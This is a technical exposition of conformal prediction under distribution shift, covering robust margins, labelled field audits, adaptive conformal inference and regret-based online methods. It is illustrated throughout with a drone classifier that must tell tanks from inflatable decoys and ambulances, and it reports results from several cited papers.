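Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) allow for two kinds of change at once in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. Every example may move a little, as when a lens gathers dust, and a small proportion of examples may change completely. They point out that their measure, unlike an f-divergence, can describe a field distribution that includes outcomes impossible in the calibration data. If the user states both limits in terms of scores, the margin follows from the definition. The user raises the coverage target by the proportion that may change completely, then adds the largest allowed small move to the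 threshold.

This example uses the 19 calibration scores from the first worked example, with α = 0.1, and a new image for which the model outputs 0.78 for truck, 0.13 for decoy, 0.08 for ambulance and 0.01 for tank.

| Assumed worst case | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.72 | {truck} |
| 5% of examples change completely | 0.88 | {truck, decoy} |
| The same, and every score may rise by 0.05 | 0.93 | {truck, decoy, ambulance} |
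| 10% of examples change completely | infinite | all four labels |

The last row holds for any calibration set, however large. If the enemy can give a fraction α of the examples any score, he can put all of them above any finite threshold, so a margin against total variation cannot protect against a change as large as the miss rate α. At α = 0.1 it protects against changes below ten percentage points, and at α = 0.01 against changes below one. The inflatable tanks moved the distribution by 22 points, so a developer who had foreseen them could have got a guarantee only by returning every label.

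Someone also has to supply the limit. Zhao and colleagues assume that the designers know it. This is reasonable in their F-16 simulation, where they added altitude noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration data and 3.5 feet to the deployment data. A military developer might measure how far the scores moved between past months and use the largest move as the limit. That would cover ordinary drift in weather and equipment fairly well, but it assumes that the enemy will do nothing new. Margins seem best suited to small changes of a kind the developers have already recorded.

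### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the question

Unlabelled footage is plentiful, but in general it is not enough to learn the new thresholds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves this using two scenarios that produce the same footage but need different thresholds.

In an example with tanks and decoys, 40 of every 100 vehicles a drone sees clearly look like tanks, 20 are blurred shapes under nets, and 40 are trucks and ambulances.

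| What the drone sees | Vehicles | Honest world | Deceptive world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tank shapes | 40 | 40 tanks | 40 inflatable decoys |
| Blurred shapes under nets | 20 | 10 tanks, 10 decoys | 10 tanks, 10 decoys |
| Trucks and ambulances | 40 | as they look | as they look |

The developers have the same old labelled images in both worlds, and the same new unlabelled images, however many of those they collect. Suppose the label "decoy" scores at most 0.5 on the shapes under nets and 0.98 on the plain tank shapes. In the honest world, a decoy threshold of 0.5 covers every decoy. In the deceptive world, four decoys in five look like tanks, so the threshold has to be 0.98.

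A method without field labels receives the same information in both worlds, so it returns the same sets, apart from any random choices. To cover 90% of the decoys in the deceptive world, it can miss at most five of the 50, so it must include "decoy" for at least 35 of the 40 plain tank shapes. It does the same in the honest world, where all 40 are real tanks. There, the extra label adds at least 0.35 labels to the average set and sends at least 35 of the 40 tanks to the operator unnecessarily. More footage doesn't help, because it only confirms that 40% of vehicles look like tanks.

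The result concerns useful sets, because returning every label would cover every class in both worlds.

The result no longer applies if an assumption rules out one of the worlds. Under covariate shift, an image that looks like a tank is a decoy as often as it was in the old data, so the old labels show which world is real, as long as the old data included such images. Under label shift, if the old decoys never looked like tanks, the new ones don't either, and the old class thresholds remain correct. Assuming a limit on the overall size of the change also helps, because it narrows the range of worlds that the thresholds must cover. In the tank example, each assumption is a claim about what the enemy has done with his decoys, and the images cannot confirm it.

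Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can give worse coverage than making no correction. The researchers simulated a pure label shift with ten classes and a 90% coverage target. Coverage of the worst class was 87.9% with one shared threshold and 89.1% with separate class thresholds set on the old data. It fell to 82.8% with likelihood-ratio weights, which assume a covariate shift.

They then used real changes of source to compare a shared threshold with a separate threshold for each class, again using only old labels and a 90% target. NTU-60 contains recordings of people performing 60 actions, which the classifier identifies from joint movement. The other collections contain pictures.

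| Change from old data to new | Overall coverage, shared → separate | Worst class, shared → separate | Average set size, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, different people | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| NTU-60, different camera view | 92.4% → 92.8% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| NTU-60 to another sensor, five actions | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
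| Small photographs, added noise | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

In the clip-art row, overall coverage was eight points above the target while the worst class had only 19%, a failure that monitoring the overall figure alone would miss. Separate thresholds mostly fixed this, but they did not help with the change of sensor, where at least a quarter of the sets were empty. On the sketches they improved the worst class, but average coverage across the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the sets nearly tripled in size. The old thresholds did not indicate in advance which of these outcomes would occur.

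### Auditing with labelled field images

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proposes an audit as the remedy. The audit establishes the true classes of a sample of field vehicles and uses those labels alone to compute a new threshold for each class. The user chooses α as before, and also δ, the accepted chance that the audit goes wrong for at least one class. With K classes, the procedure is as follows.

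1. For each class, collect m labelled field images and sort the scores of their true label.
2. Find the smallest k for which a binomial count, with m trials and success probability 1−α, reaches k with probability at most δ/(2K).
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the class's threshold. If no k up to m qualifies, the threshold is infinite.

With probability at least 1−δ, the thresholds from this one audit cover every class at the target rate. This guarantee is stronger than the one for ordinary class thresholds, whose coverage holds only on average over calibration sets.

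The stronger guarantee has a minimum price. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest of the m scores. It is too low only if all m scores fall below the correct threshold, which happens with probability (1−α)ᵐ for continuous scores. That probability must be no greater than δ/(2K), so each class needs at least

m = ⌈ln(δ/2K) / ln(1−α)⌉

labels. For the drone's four classes and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 49 labels per class at α = 0.1 and 505 at α = 0.01. If the unit identifies vehicles as they come, instead of seeking out each class, the rarest class sets the cost. The last column assumes that one vehicle in 20 is an ambulance.

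| α | Labels per class | Labels for four classes | Vehicles to identify, on average, to find enough ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 196 | 980 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 396 | 1,980 |
| 0.01 | 505 | 2,020 | 10,100 |

With 49 images and the audit's rule, the chance that a class has coverage below 90% is about 0.6%. An ordinary class threshold needs only nine images at α = 0.1, but it doesn't give that assurance.

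The audited threshold is also very cautious at the minimum of 49 labels, where it covers 98% of the class on average. With 200 labels it covers 95%, so the prediction sets still contain more candidate labels than a 90% target requires. In larger audits, halving the excess coverage takes about four times as many labels. The paper proves that no threshold rule with fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

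Replacing a large set of old labelled examples with a small set of new ones can lower coverage and make prediction sets larger. The researchers ran the audit on the NTU-60 recordings of new people, drawing new labelled examples 200 times, and measured average coverage over the six weakest of the 60 actions. Class thresholds from the old data, with about 334 examples per action, reached 79.3% coverage with sets averaging 4.61 labels. Ordinary class thresholds from 19 new examples per action reached only 75.7%, with sets averaging 7.04 labels. They overtook the old thresholds at about 42 new examples per action, or some 2,500 in total.

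With 60 classes, the audited thresholds all become finite at 74 labels per action. At 79 labels, the audited sets were 4.4 times as large as ordinary sets from the same labels, and at 149 they were 2.25 times as large. The drone has only four classes, so its minimum is lower, but a developer will probably need well over 49 labels per class before the sets are small enough to be useful.

Rare classes cause more trouble than the formula for m implies. One simulation had 345 classes, each needing 91 labels, and drew 345 × 91 = 31,395 labels from a stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. On average, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite. A unit can avoid much of this waste by deliberately looking for ambulances, provided the ones it finds are typical of those the drone will encounter. If all the ambulances it identifies are parked at a known field hospital,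 the audit certifies the threshold only for parked ambulances.

### Predicting where the classifier fails

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use field labels differently in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. They keep the old classifier unchanged and train a second, simpler model to predict whether the classifier's best guess is right. They use half of the field labels to train this audit model and the other half to set the conformal threshold. Because the threshold is set on field data, overall coverage meets the target even if the audit model is useless.

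One version uses the audit model to correct the classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier gives "tank" a score of 0.97 for a tank-like image, but the audit model has learned from field labels that such guesses are right only 40% of the time. The method lowers the score for "tank" to 0.40 and divides the remaining 0.60 among the other labels according to past mistakes. If nearly all the false tanks were decoys, "decoy" gets almost 0.60, and the prediction set will normally contain both labels. The audit model cannot distinguish an inflatable tank from a real one either, but it can learn that the classifier is now overconfident about such images.

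Zhou and colleagues compared this version with ordinary conformal prediction and with retraining the classifier on the new labels. In each test, 10% of the field data came from a changed source: ambiguous examples in the simulation, a second hospital in the tissue images, and very low contrast in the photographs. Every method had 500 field labels, and overall coverage was between 89% and 91% for all of them. The table shows coverage on the inputs where the old classifier was least reliable.

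| Test | Method | Coverage, least reliable inputs | Average set size, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, 5 classes | ordinary | 44.9% | 1.21 |
| | retrained classifier | 70.0% | 2.64 |
| | audit model | 77.7% | 1.79 |
| Tissue images, tumour or not | ordinary | 19.7% | 1.04 |
| | retrained classifier | 88.8% | 1.25 |
| | audit model | 78.8% | 1.05 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | ordinary | 44.3% | 1.94 |
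| | retrained classifier | 80.2% | 7.27 |
| | audit model | 85.9% | 3.74 |

Ordinary conformal prediction used the same field labels to set its threshold, so fresh calibration data alone didn't protect the hard cases. The audit model gave a large improvement in all three tests, though retraining covered the hardest tissue images better with only slightly larger sets. On the least reliable photographs, the audited sets covered the true label mainly by including most of the labels, 8.2 of the ten on average. A drone with sets like that would hand over or stop nearly every such engagement, which is still much better than a confident wrong answer.

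The improvement depends on how good the audit model is, and therefore on the number of labels. In the simulation, coverage of the unreliable examples was 66.8% with 200 labels and 84.0% with 1,000. A second version of the method sets thresholds that guarantee coverage separately for images the audit model classifies as reliable and as unreliable. Its guarantee for the truly unreliable images weakens when the audit model misclassifies images. If 10% of images are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all images, the guaranteed coverage of the truly unreliable group falls by 1.1 × 0.02/0.10, or 22 percentage points.

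Neither version guarantees coverage for each true class. If the classifier is usually right about trucks, an ambulance that looks like a truck may count as a reliable case and get the set {truck}. The drone's first few hundred labels should therefore go toward setting class thresholds, especially for ambulances. An audit model makes sense once there are labels to spare.

Both kinds of audit assume that the labelled vehicles and the ones the drone sees next come from the same source. If the unit needs three weeks to identify enough vehicles and the enemy changes its decoys every two weeks, the labelled set will include both old and new decoys, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the vehicles now in the field.

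## Adaptive conformal inference: correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each label as soon as it arrives instead of collecting labels for an audit. Their method widens the next prediction set after a miss and narrows it by a smaller amount when the current set contains the true label. Over a long sequence, the miss rate approaches the target for any data. Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, note that this holds even if a malicious adversary chooses the data.

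### The update rule

A round consists of one prediction and its feedback label, which is the true identity of the object or simply word of whether the set contained it. The user's target miss rate α stays fixed. The method computes the threshold from a second level, αₜ, which it changes after every round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

- αₜ is the working level in round t, and normally starts at α.
- errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label in round t, and 0 if it didn't.
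- γ is the step size, a small positive number. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005.

The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, as in split conformal prediction, but with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−αₜ)⌉. The prediction set contains every label if k is larger than n and is empty if k is zero or less.

At α = 0.1, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.9γ. A lower αₜ means a larger k and a higher threshold, so more labels enter the next set. A covered round raises αₜ by 0.1γ, which eventually lowers the threshold. One miss therefore cancels nine covered rounds, and αₜ stays steady only if about one round in ten is a miss.

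### Ten rounds by hand

This example uses the 19 calibration scores from the first section, α = 0.1 and a large step size of 0.05 to make the changes easy to see. A miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and a covered round raises it by 0.005.

| Round | αₜ | Threshold | True label and its score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.72 | truck, 0.33 | covered |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.72 | tank, 0.08 | covered |
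| 3 | 0.110 | 0.72 | decoy, 0.80 | miss |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.88 | tank, 0.11 | covered |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.88 | decoy, 0.80 | covered |
| 6 | 0.075 | 0.88 | decoy, 0.93 | miss |
| 7 | 0.030 | infinite | truck, 0.19 | covered |
| 8 | 0.035 | infinite | tank, 0.05 | covered |
| 9 | 0.040 | infinite | decoy, 0.46 | covered |
| 10 | 0.045 | infinite | truck, 0.28 | covered |

The decoys in rounds 3 and 5 have the same score, but only the second is covered, because the miss in round 3 raised the threshold to 0.88. After the second miss, the set contains all four labels for four rounds, so the drone can't engage anything, including the tank in round 8. In round 11, αₜ is back at 0.05 and the threshold at 0.88.

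The threshold stays at 0.72 for the first three rounds although αₜ rises each time. As Principato and Stoltz point out, when the calibration set is fixed, αₜ affects the threshold only through the rank k. With 19 scores there are only 21 possible ranks, from 0 to 20, so the threshold moves in jumps. A larger calibration set gives finer control. With 999 images, a level of 0.03 would still give a finite threshold, the 970th smallest score.

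### Why the miss rate approaches the target

The proof has two steps. The first shows that αₜ stays between −γ and 1+γ if it starts between 0 and 1.

αₜ never moves below −γ or above 1 + γ. Each round changes it by at most γ, so it could only fall below −γ if it were already below zero. But when αₜ is below zero, the set contains every label, so the round can't be a miss and αₜ must rise. Likewise, when αₜ is above 1, the set is empty, so the round must be a miss and αₜ must fall.

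The second step adds up the updates. Let M be the number of misses in T rounds and A the working level at the end. Each round adds γα, and each miss subtracts γ, so all the intermediate levels cancel and

A = α₁ + γ(Tα − M).

In the table, two misses in ten rounds are one more than the target allows, and αₜ ends 0.05 × 1 below its starting point. Rearranging gives

M/T − α = (α₁ − A)/(γT).

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the target. Since A lies between −γ and 1+γ, the difference α₁ − A is at most max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ in size. Therefore

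|M/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(γT),

which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The proof does not use probability, so the bound holds even if the vehicles are not exchangeable, the classifier is poor, or the developers retrain it or replace the calibration set between rounds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar bound for a version that adds the correction directly to the threshold and so needs no calibration set. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, its gap is at most 21/T.

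The proof needs errₜ in every round. If the unit never learns what a vehicle was, it can't make that round's update, and the sum doesn't cover that round. Late and missing labels need other methods.

The guarantee also requires the prediction set to include every label when αₜ falls below zero. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) restates the theorem with the condition that αₜ is not clipped. Programmers often restrict such a number to between 0 and 1, but doing so here breaks the guarantee. Suppose the drone has 2,000 calibration images, γ is 0.005, and the software resets any negative αₜ to zero. At zero, the set contains every label, so the round is covered and αₜ rises to 0.0005. The threshold is now the largest calibration score. If an enemy shows a vehicle with a higher score, the miss should lower αₜ to −0.004, and nine covered rounds would have to follow before another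 miss was possible. The reset reduces those nine rounds to one, so an enemy who keeps showing such vehicles can cause a miss every second round indefinitely.

Capping the set's size causes a similar problem. Cao and Bansal use the method in a robot's safety filter, where the set is a region of states the robot might be in. They limit the region's size because a very large one would include physically meaningless states. Their bound on the miss rate then has an extra term and holds only with a stated probability, and only if the robot's new run is exchangeable with recorded ones. A developer who removes "ambulance" from the drone's largest sets so that it can keep attacking would also lose the guarantee.

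### What the bound is worth in numbers

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound on the gap is (0.9 + 0.005)/(0.005T) = 181/T. This is about 0.18 after 1,000 labelled rounds and falls to 0.01 only after 18,100. A larger step size gives a much tighter bound.

| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap after T rounds | 181/T | 19/T |
| Largest gap after 1,000 rounds | 18.1 points | 1.9 points |
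| Rounds until the gap is at most 1 point | 18,100 | 1,900 |
| Most misses above the target number, counted from the start | 21 | 3 |
| Misses in a row before the set contains every label, from αₜ = 0.1 | 23 | 3 |
| The same, from the highest possible αₜ | 223 | 23 |

The figure of 18 points is the limit on how far the miss rate can fall below the target. The limit above the target is tighter because excess misses push αₜ down, and from 0.1 it has only a short way to fall. By the same formula, the miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 21/T at the smaller step size, so after 1,000 rounds the miss rate is at most 12.1%. For someone worried about misses, this one-sided bound is far more useful than the published two-sided one, though it applies only to the whole record from the first round.

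Within that record, misses can come in long runs. At γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045. If αₜ starts at 0.1, 22 misses in a row bring it to 0.001, and the 23rd takes it below zero. The next set then contains every label, so the run has to end. It may end sooner if the rising threshold reaches the new scores or if the calibration set is small. With 19 calibration images, the set contains every label as soon as αₜ is below 0.05, which takes 12 misses.

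A long period without misses allows a longer run of misses later. After 400 covered rounds in a row, αₜ has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, and it takes 67 consecutive misses to bring it below zero. After 1,800 covered rounds, αₜ reaches its ceiling near 1, and the longest possible run of misses is 223. The classifier would have to be almost certain of the right answer nearly every time to reach that ceiling, because the threshold falls with each covered round. Weather and terrain would seldom produce such a period, but an enemy who understood the rule could do so by showing easily identified vehicles for weeks before deploying new decoys.

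*Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) applies the same sum to any stretch of consecutive rounds. The shortfall in coverage over a window of w rounds equals the fall in αₜ divided by γw. If αₜ drops from 0.10 to 0.01 over 50 vehicles at γ = 0.005, coverage in that window was 54%, which is 0.09/0.25 = 36 points below the 90% target. An operator who can see αₜ can therefore calculate the recent miss rate from its change. The long-run guarantee permits such windows, and Sanchela and Anand find that they are most likely after sudden changes.

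### Typical behaviour and the choice of step size

The worst-case bound allows for a completely wrong starting level. Gibbs and Candès also analyse a milder case, in which conditions change once and the method then moves towards the new level that gives exactly the target miss rate. Suppose that level falls from 0.1 to 0.04. In their simple model, which ignores random variation, the miss rate first jumps to 15.6%. At γ = 0.005, the excess over the target then halves about every 150 rounds and averages about 1.2 percentage points over 1,000 rounds. At γ = 0.05, it halves about every 14 rounds.

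So far this favours a large step, but a large step also reacts strongly to chance misses, which makes the method unstable. If the field data matched the calibration data and never changed, ordinary conformal prediction would hold coverage steady, while the adaptive method would keep moving it up and down, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points at γ = 0.005 and 4.7 at γ = 0.05. At the larger step, αₜ = 0 is only about two standard deviations below the target, so the method would regularly produce sets containing every label even though the data had not changed.

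In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) study the version that adjusts the threshold directly. They prove that with a constant step size, its coverage keeps returning to values near 0% and near 100%, even on stable data. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and with a small step such extremes should be rare. They also ran this version, with a step size of 0.05, on 45,000 shuffled ImageNet photographs. Long-run average coverage quickly converged to 90%, while coverage at individual moments kept oscillating. Coverage over the last 1,000 photographs looked steadier than with a perfect fixed threshold. They attribute this to overcorrection, because after several chance misses the method returns an overly wide set to ensure coverage in the next round.

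This drawback is partly unavoidable. Prediction sets with exactly 90% coverage would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds, give or take 30 by chance. The adaptive method with γ = 0.05 allows at most three misses above the target number and 19 below it, so it has to widen and narrow its sets in response to chance. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that any method has this drawback on stable data if it forces the long-run gap to shrink faster than 1/√T, and the constant-step method forces it to shrink like 1/T.

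Wide swings also make the sets larger on average. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, calculated that with normally distributed errors and a target miss rate of 1%, a step size of 0.05 makes intervals 3.38% longer than no adaptation. They also warn that large steps often produce infinite intervals. But adaptation was clearly worthwhile when errors persisted from one round to the next. In a simulated series with a 90% target, coverage was 72.6% without adaptation, 90% with a step size of 0.01 and 92% with a step size of 0.05. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, measured the swings by adding up the changes in interval width over 500 rounds. The total rose markedly with the step size while coverage stayed near its 80% target, so a developer who checks only coverage would not notice the swings.

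In Gibbs and Candès's formula, the best step size is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal level per round. A step of 0.005 suits an ideal level that moves by a total of 0.0125 over 1,000 rounds, and a step of 0.05 suits one that moves a hundred times as fast. The theorem behind the formula is loose even with the right step. In its most favourable case, at γ = 0.005, it guarantees only that the typical gap between a round's miss rate and the target is at most about seven percentage points. It also assumes a fixed model, a particular kind of random environment and a known amount of change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) states that none of these assumptions is reasonable in practice, and replaces the formula with an automatic choice of step size. In 2021 Gibbs and Candès simply chose 0.005 because it kept αₜ fairly stable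 while still letting it follow the changes they saw.

The inflatable tanks have the highest score, 0.98, and their share of all images has risen from 2% to 24%. If the developers keep their 1,000 old calibration images, the threshold reaches 0.98 when αₜ falls to about 0.02. At γ = 0.005, this takes about 90 labelled vehicles on average, compared with about 39 for the weights that favour recent labels.

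With the threshold at 0.98, the sets cover every vehicle. This is more coverage than the target, so the method gradually raises αₜ again until images that look like tanks get the set {tank} and the misses return. From then on, the sets for these images alternate between {tank} and {tank, decoy}, and the drone misses roughly four inflatable decoys in ten, which brings the overall miss rate to 10%. Adding the new labels to the calibration set would speed up the first reaction, but the alternation would return, because the method narrows its sets whenever fewer than one round in ten is a miss. A user who wants the extra coverage can set a lower α.

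### The first demonstrations

Gibbs and Candès first tested the method on stock-market volatility. For each trading day, they predicted the square of a stock's daily return from its earlier returns with GARCH, a standard financial model. They refitted the model every day to the last 1,250 trading days, or about five years. The score was the size of the error divided by the predicted volatility, and the calibration scores came from the same window. They set the target coverage to 90% and the step size to 0.005.

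They compared the adaptive method with one that kept αₜ at 0.1 but was otherwise identical. Both were refitted daily with fresh calibration data, so only the update rule differed. They measured local coverage over 500 days at a time because a longer average could hide temporary failures. The fixed method's local coverage was at times far from 90% on some stocks, and during the 2008 financial crisis it failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive method's local coverage varied no more than would be expected by chance if each day had an independent 10% probability of a miss, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points over 500 days.

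Gibbs and Candès state that they picked the four stocks in the main text from a group of 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the size of the improvement on those four is not typical. The adaptive method performed well on all 12, and the appendix shows the other eight.

In a second run on the stocks, the researchers used the plain error as the score, without dividing by the predicted volatility, and the local coverage of the adaptive method swung much more widely. Plain errors grow in turbulent markets, so the ideal level moves further and αₜ has to change more to follow it. A larger step size helped only in part. For drone developers, this suggests looking for a score that behaves similarly in summer and winter before tuning γ.

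The second dataset came from the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to estimate county results on election night. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of that method for 3,111 counties, predicting Joe Biden's votes from demographic data and the previous election. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone, to imitate the way results arrive. Predictions began after the first 500 counties. With a fixed level, local coverage over 300 counties fell sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method kept it near 90%, again with deviations no larger than expected by chance.

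These tests show that the method can follow real changes much faster than the worst-case bound suggests. Neither test included an opponent who responded to the predictions, and in both the method predicted a number instead of a class. Later results on the size of the sets are less favorable. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the method met its 90% target and was among the best three in a first round of tests. On a larger data collection, it ranked third of those three, behind a split conformal method and ordinary parametric intervals.

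## What long-run coverage promises, and how later algorithms strengthen it

The guarantee of Gibbs and Candès concerns a record of past rounds. For any sequence of vehicles,

(rounds up to T in which the set contained the true label) / T → 1 − α

as T grows. This is long-run coverage, and no probability appears in it. Split conformal prediction, by contrast, promises a probability for the next round, but only on exchangeable data.

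Long-run coverage of 90% doesn't imply that the next prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. Suppose a drone's sets contain the true label nine times in a row, miss on the tenth, and repeat this pattern indefinitely. Coverage is 90%, but anyone who has noticed the pattern knows in advance whether the next set will contain the true label.

### A rule that never looks at the image

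In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe a way to meet a 90% long-run coverage target without making useful predictions. The software returns every label in nine rounds out of ten and an empty set in the tenth. The full sets always cover the true label and the empty ones always miss it, whatever the enemy does, so the count of misses after any number of rounds is within one of the target. This is closer than adaptive conformal inference can guarantee. On the drone, the full sets stop the engagement because they contain "ambulance", and the empty ones go to the operator, who learns nothing from them.

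The rule becomes dangerous if the software instead returns only the classifier's best guess in every tenth round. Coverage is still at least 90% on any sequence, because the full sets in the other nine rounds always contain the true label. But the drone now attacks only on the tenth-round guesses, and all of those may be wrong. Coverage over all rounds therefore does not usefully limit the error rate among the rounds in which the drone attacks.

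### Regret under the quantile loss

To rule out such methods, researchers add a second requirement, which also counts how far each threshold was from the score it needed to reach. Let S be the score of the true label and q the threshold. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, is

- (1 − α)(S − q) if S is above q, which is a miss;
- α(q − S) if S is at or below q.

At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.18 when the threshold is 0.2 too low and 0.02 when it is 0.2 too high. Raising a fixed threshold slightly therefore reduces the loss in each missed round by nine times as much as it increases the loss in each covered one. The two effects balance when there are nine covered rounds for every miss, so the fixed threshold with the smallest total loss covers about 90% of the record.

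Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. A good method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the cheating rule fails this test even on very simple data. Suppose every true label has a score of 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.5 then has no loss. The cheating rule uses a threshold of 1 in nine of every ten rounds, with a loss of 0.05 each time, and a threshold of 0 in the tenth, with a loss of 0.45. Its average loss is 0.09 per round, so its regret is 90 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate.

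Adaptive conformal inference does better because its update is a form of gradient descent on this loss. In the version that adjusts the threshold q directly, a miss raises q by 0.9 times the step size and a covered round lowers it by 0.1 times the step size. The factors 0.9 and 0.1 are the sizes of the loss's slopes on either side of S. With a step size suited to the length of the record, the regret grows only like √T.

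### Why low regret is not enough

A method can also have low regret and very poor coverage. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, give an example with a 50% target. The true scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the method's thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Every threshold is 0.1 too low, so every round is a miss and coverage is zero. The average loss is still only 0.05, compared with 0.125 for the best fixed threshold, which can't alternate with the scores, so the method's regret is negative. The same thing happens at a 90% target if each threshold is 0.02 too low, with an average loss of 0.018 compared with 0.025 for the best fixed threshold.

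Under mild conditions, low regret implies the right coverage if the rounds are independent draws from one distribution and the method sets its threshold without looking at the image. The threshold then can't track the score of the particular vehicle in front of the camera. If the threshold depends on the image, low regret no longer guarantees the right coverage, even for independent draws. For example, suppose day and night images are equally common, and the true score is 0.5 by day and 1 by night. A method that recognises night can set its threshold at 0.4 by day and 0.9 by night, and miss every time.

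Ramalingam and colleagues restore the link with a stricter measure called swap regret, which compares the method with the best replacement for each threshold it used. In the first example, replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 would have reduced the loss to zero in those rounds, so the swap regret is large. They prove that, if the scores aren't too concentrated at a few values, low swap regret is equivalent to threshold-calibrated coverage, which means that about 90% of the rounds with any given threshold are covered. The cheating rule also fails this requirement, because it has 100% coverage at one threshold and 0% at the other.

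The algorithms below differ mainly in which of these properties they guarantee and over which stretches of the record. All assume that the true label arrives after every round.

### Letting several step sizes compete

The original method requires the user to choose one step size, even though conditions may be calm for months and then change overnight. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès run eight copies of their method side by side, called experts, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. Each expert keeps its own working level αₜ, and the new method uses a weighted average of these levels.

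After every label, the method computes each expert's quantile loss and multiplies its weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how quickly an expert loses weight for poor performance. For an interval of 500 rounds and α = 0.1, the method's formula gives η ≈ 2.76. Suppose new decoys appear and covering one requires a level of 0.02. A slow expert still at 0.10 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, and a fast one at 0.03 has a loss of 0.009. The method multiplies their weights by 0.82 and 0.98, respectively. If both started with equal weights and stayed at those levels, ten such decoys would leave the slow expert with less than a fifth of the fast one's weight.

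The method also redistributes 0.1% of the total weight equally among the experts in each round, so that no expert's weight falls to zero. A fast expert whose weight had fallen to the minimum during a quiet summer would need about 50 of these decoys to catch up. An earlier expert scheme by Zaffran and colleagues counted all past losses about equally. When Gibbs and Candès simulated calm, then large jumps, then calm again, that scheme raised its step size late and never lowered it.

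For every interval of the chosen length, the theorem limits how far the average loss can exceed that of the best moving sequence of levels. The limit depends on the interval's length and how much the best level moved. The constants are very loose. For 500 rounds in which nothing changes, the theorem allows an average excess of about 0.7, although a constant level of 0.1 on stable data loses only 0.045 per round. Deriving a coverage bound from this loss bound also requires assumptions about how smoothly the scores are distributed.

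The exact long-run guarantee holds only if η and the redistributed share both shrink to zero, which makes old data count for more. Gibbs and Candès advise against this in most settings and accept a small bias in the overall miss rate so that the method reacts faster.

The method performs much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. On the stock-volatility data from the first paper, local coverage stayed near 90% for both the scaled and the unscaled errors, which had previously needed different step sizes. Over 500-day windows, coverage deviated from the target about as much as it would if misses were independent. When Gibbs and Candès grouped the days by working level, coverage was close to 90% in most groups, so on these data the method was not getting its average right by swinging between sets that were too large and too small. In a second test, on weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases,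 coverage also stayed near the target through several waves in the four large urban counties they examined.

### Control over intervals of every length

Bhatnagar and colleagues bound the regret on intervals of all lengths at once, a property called strongly adaptive regret. This helps when a unit does not know whether the enemy will change tactics every week or every three months.

Their algorithm starts a new expert in every round and keeps it active for a time proportional to the largest power of two that divides the round's number. For example, the expert from round 96 stays active 32 times as long as the one from round 97. At any moment, a few newer experts use only recent data and a few older ones use longer records. The number of active experts grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The method averages their thresholds, giving more weight to experts with lower losses.

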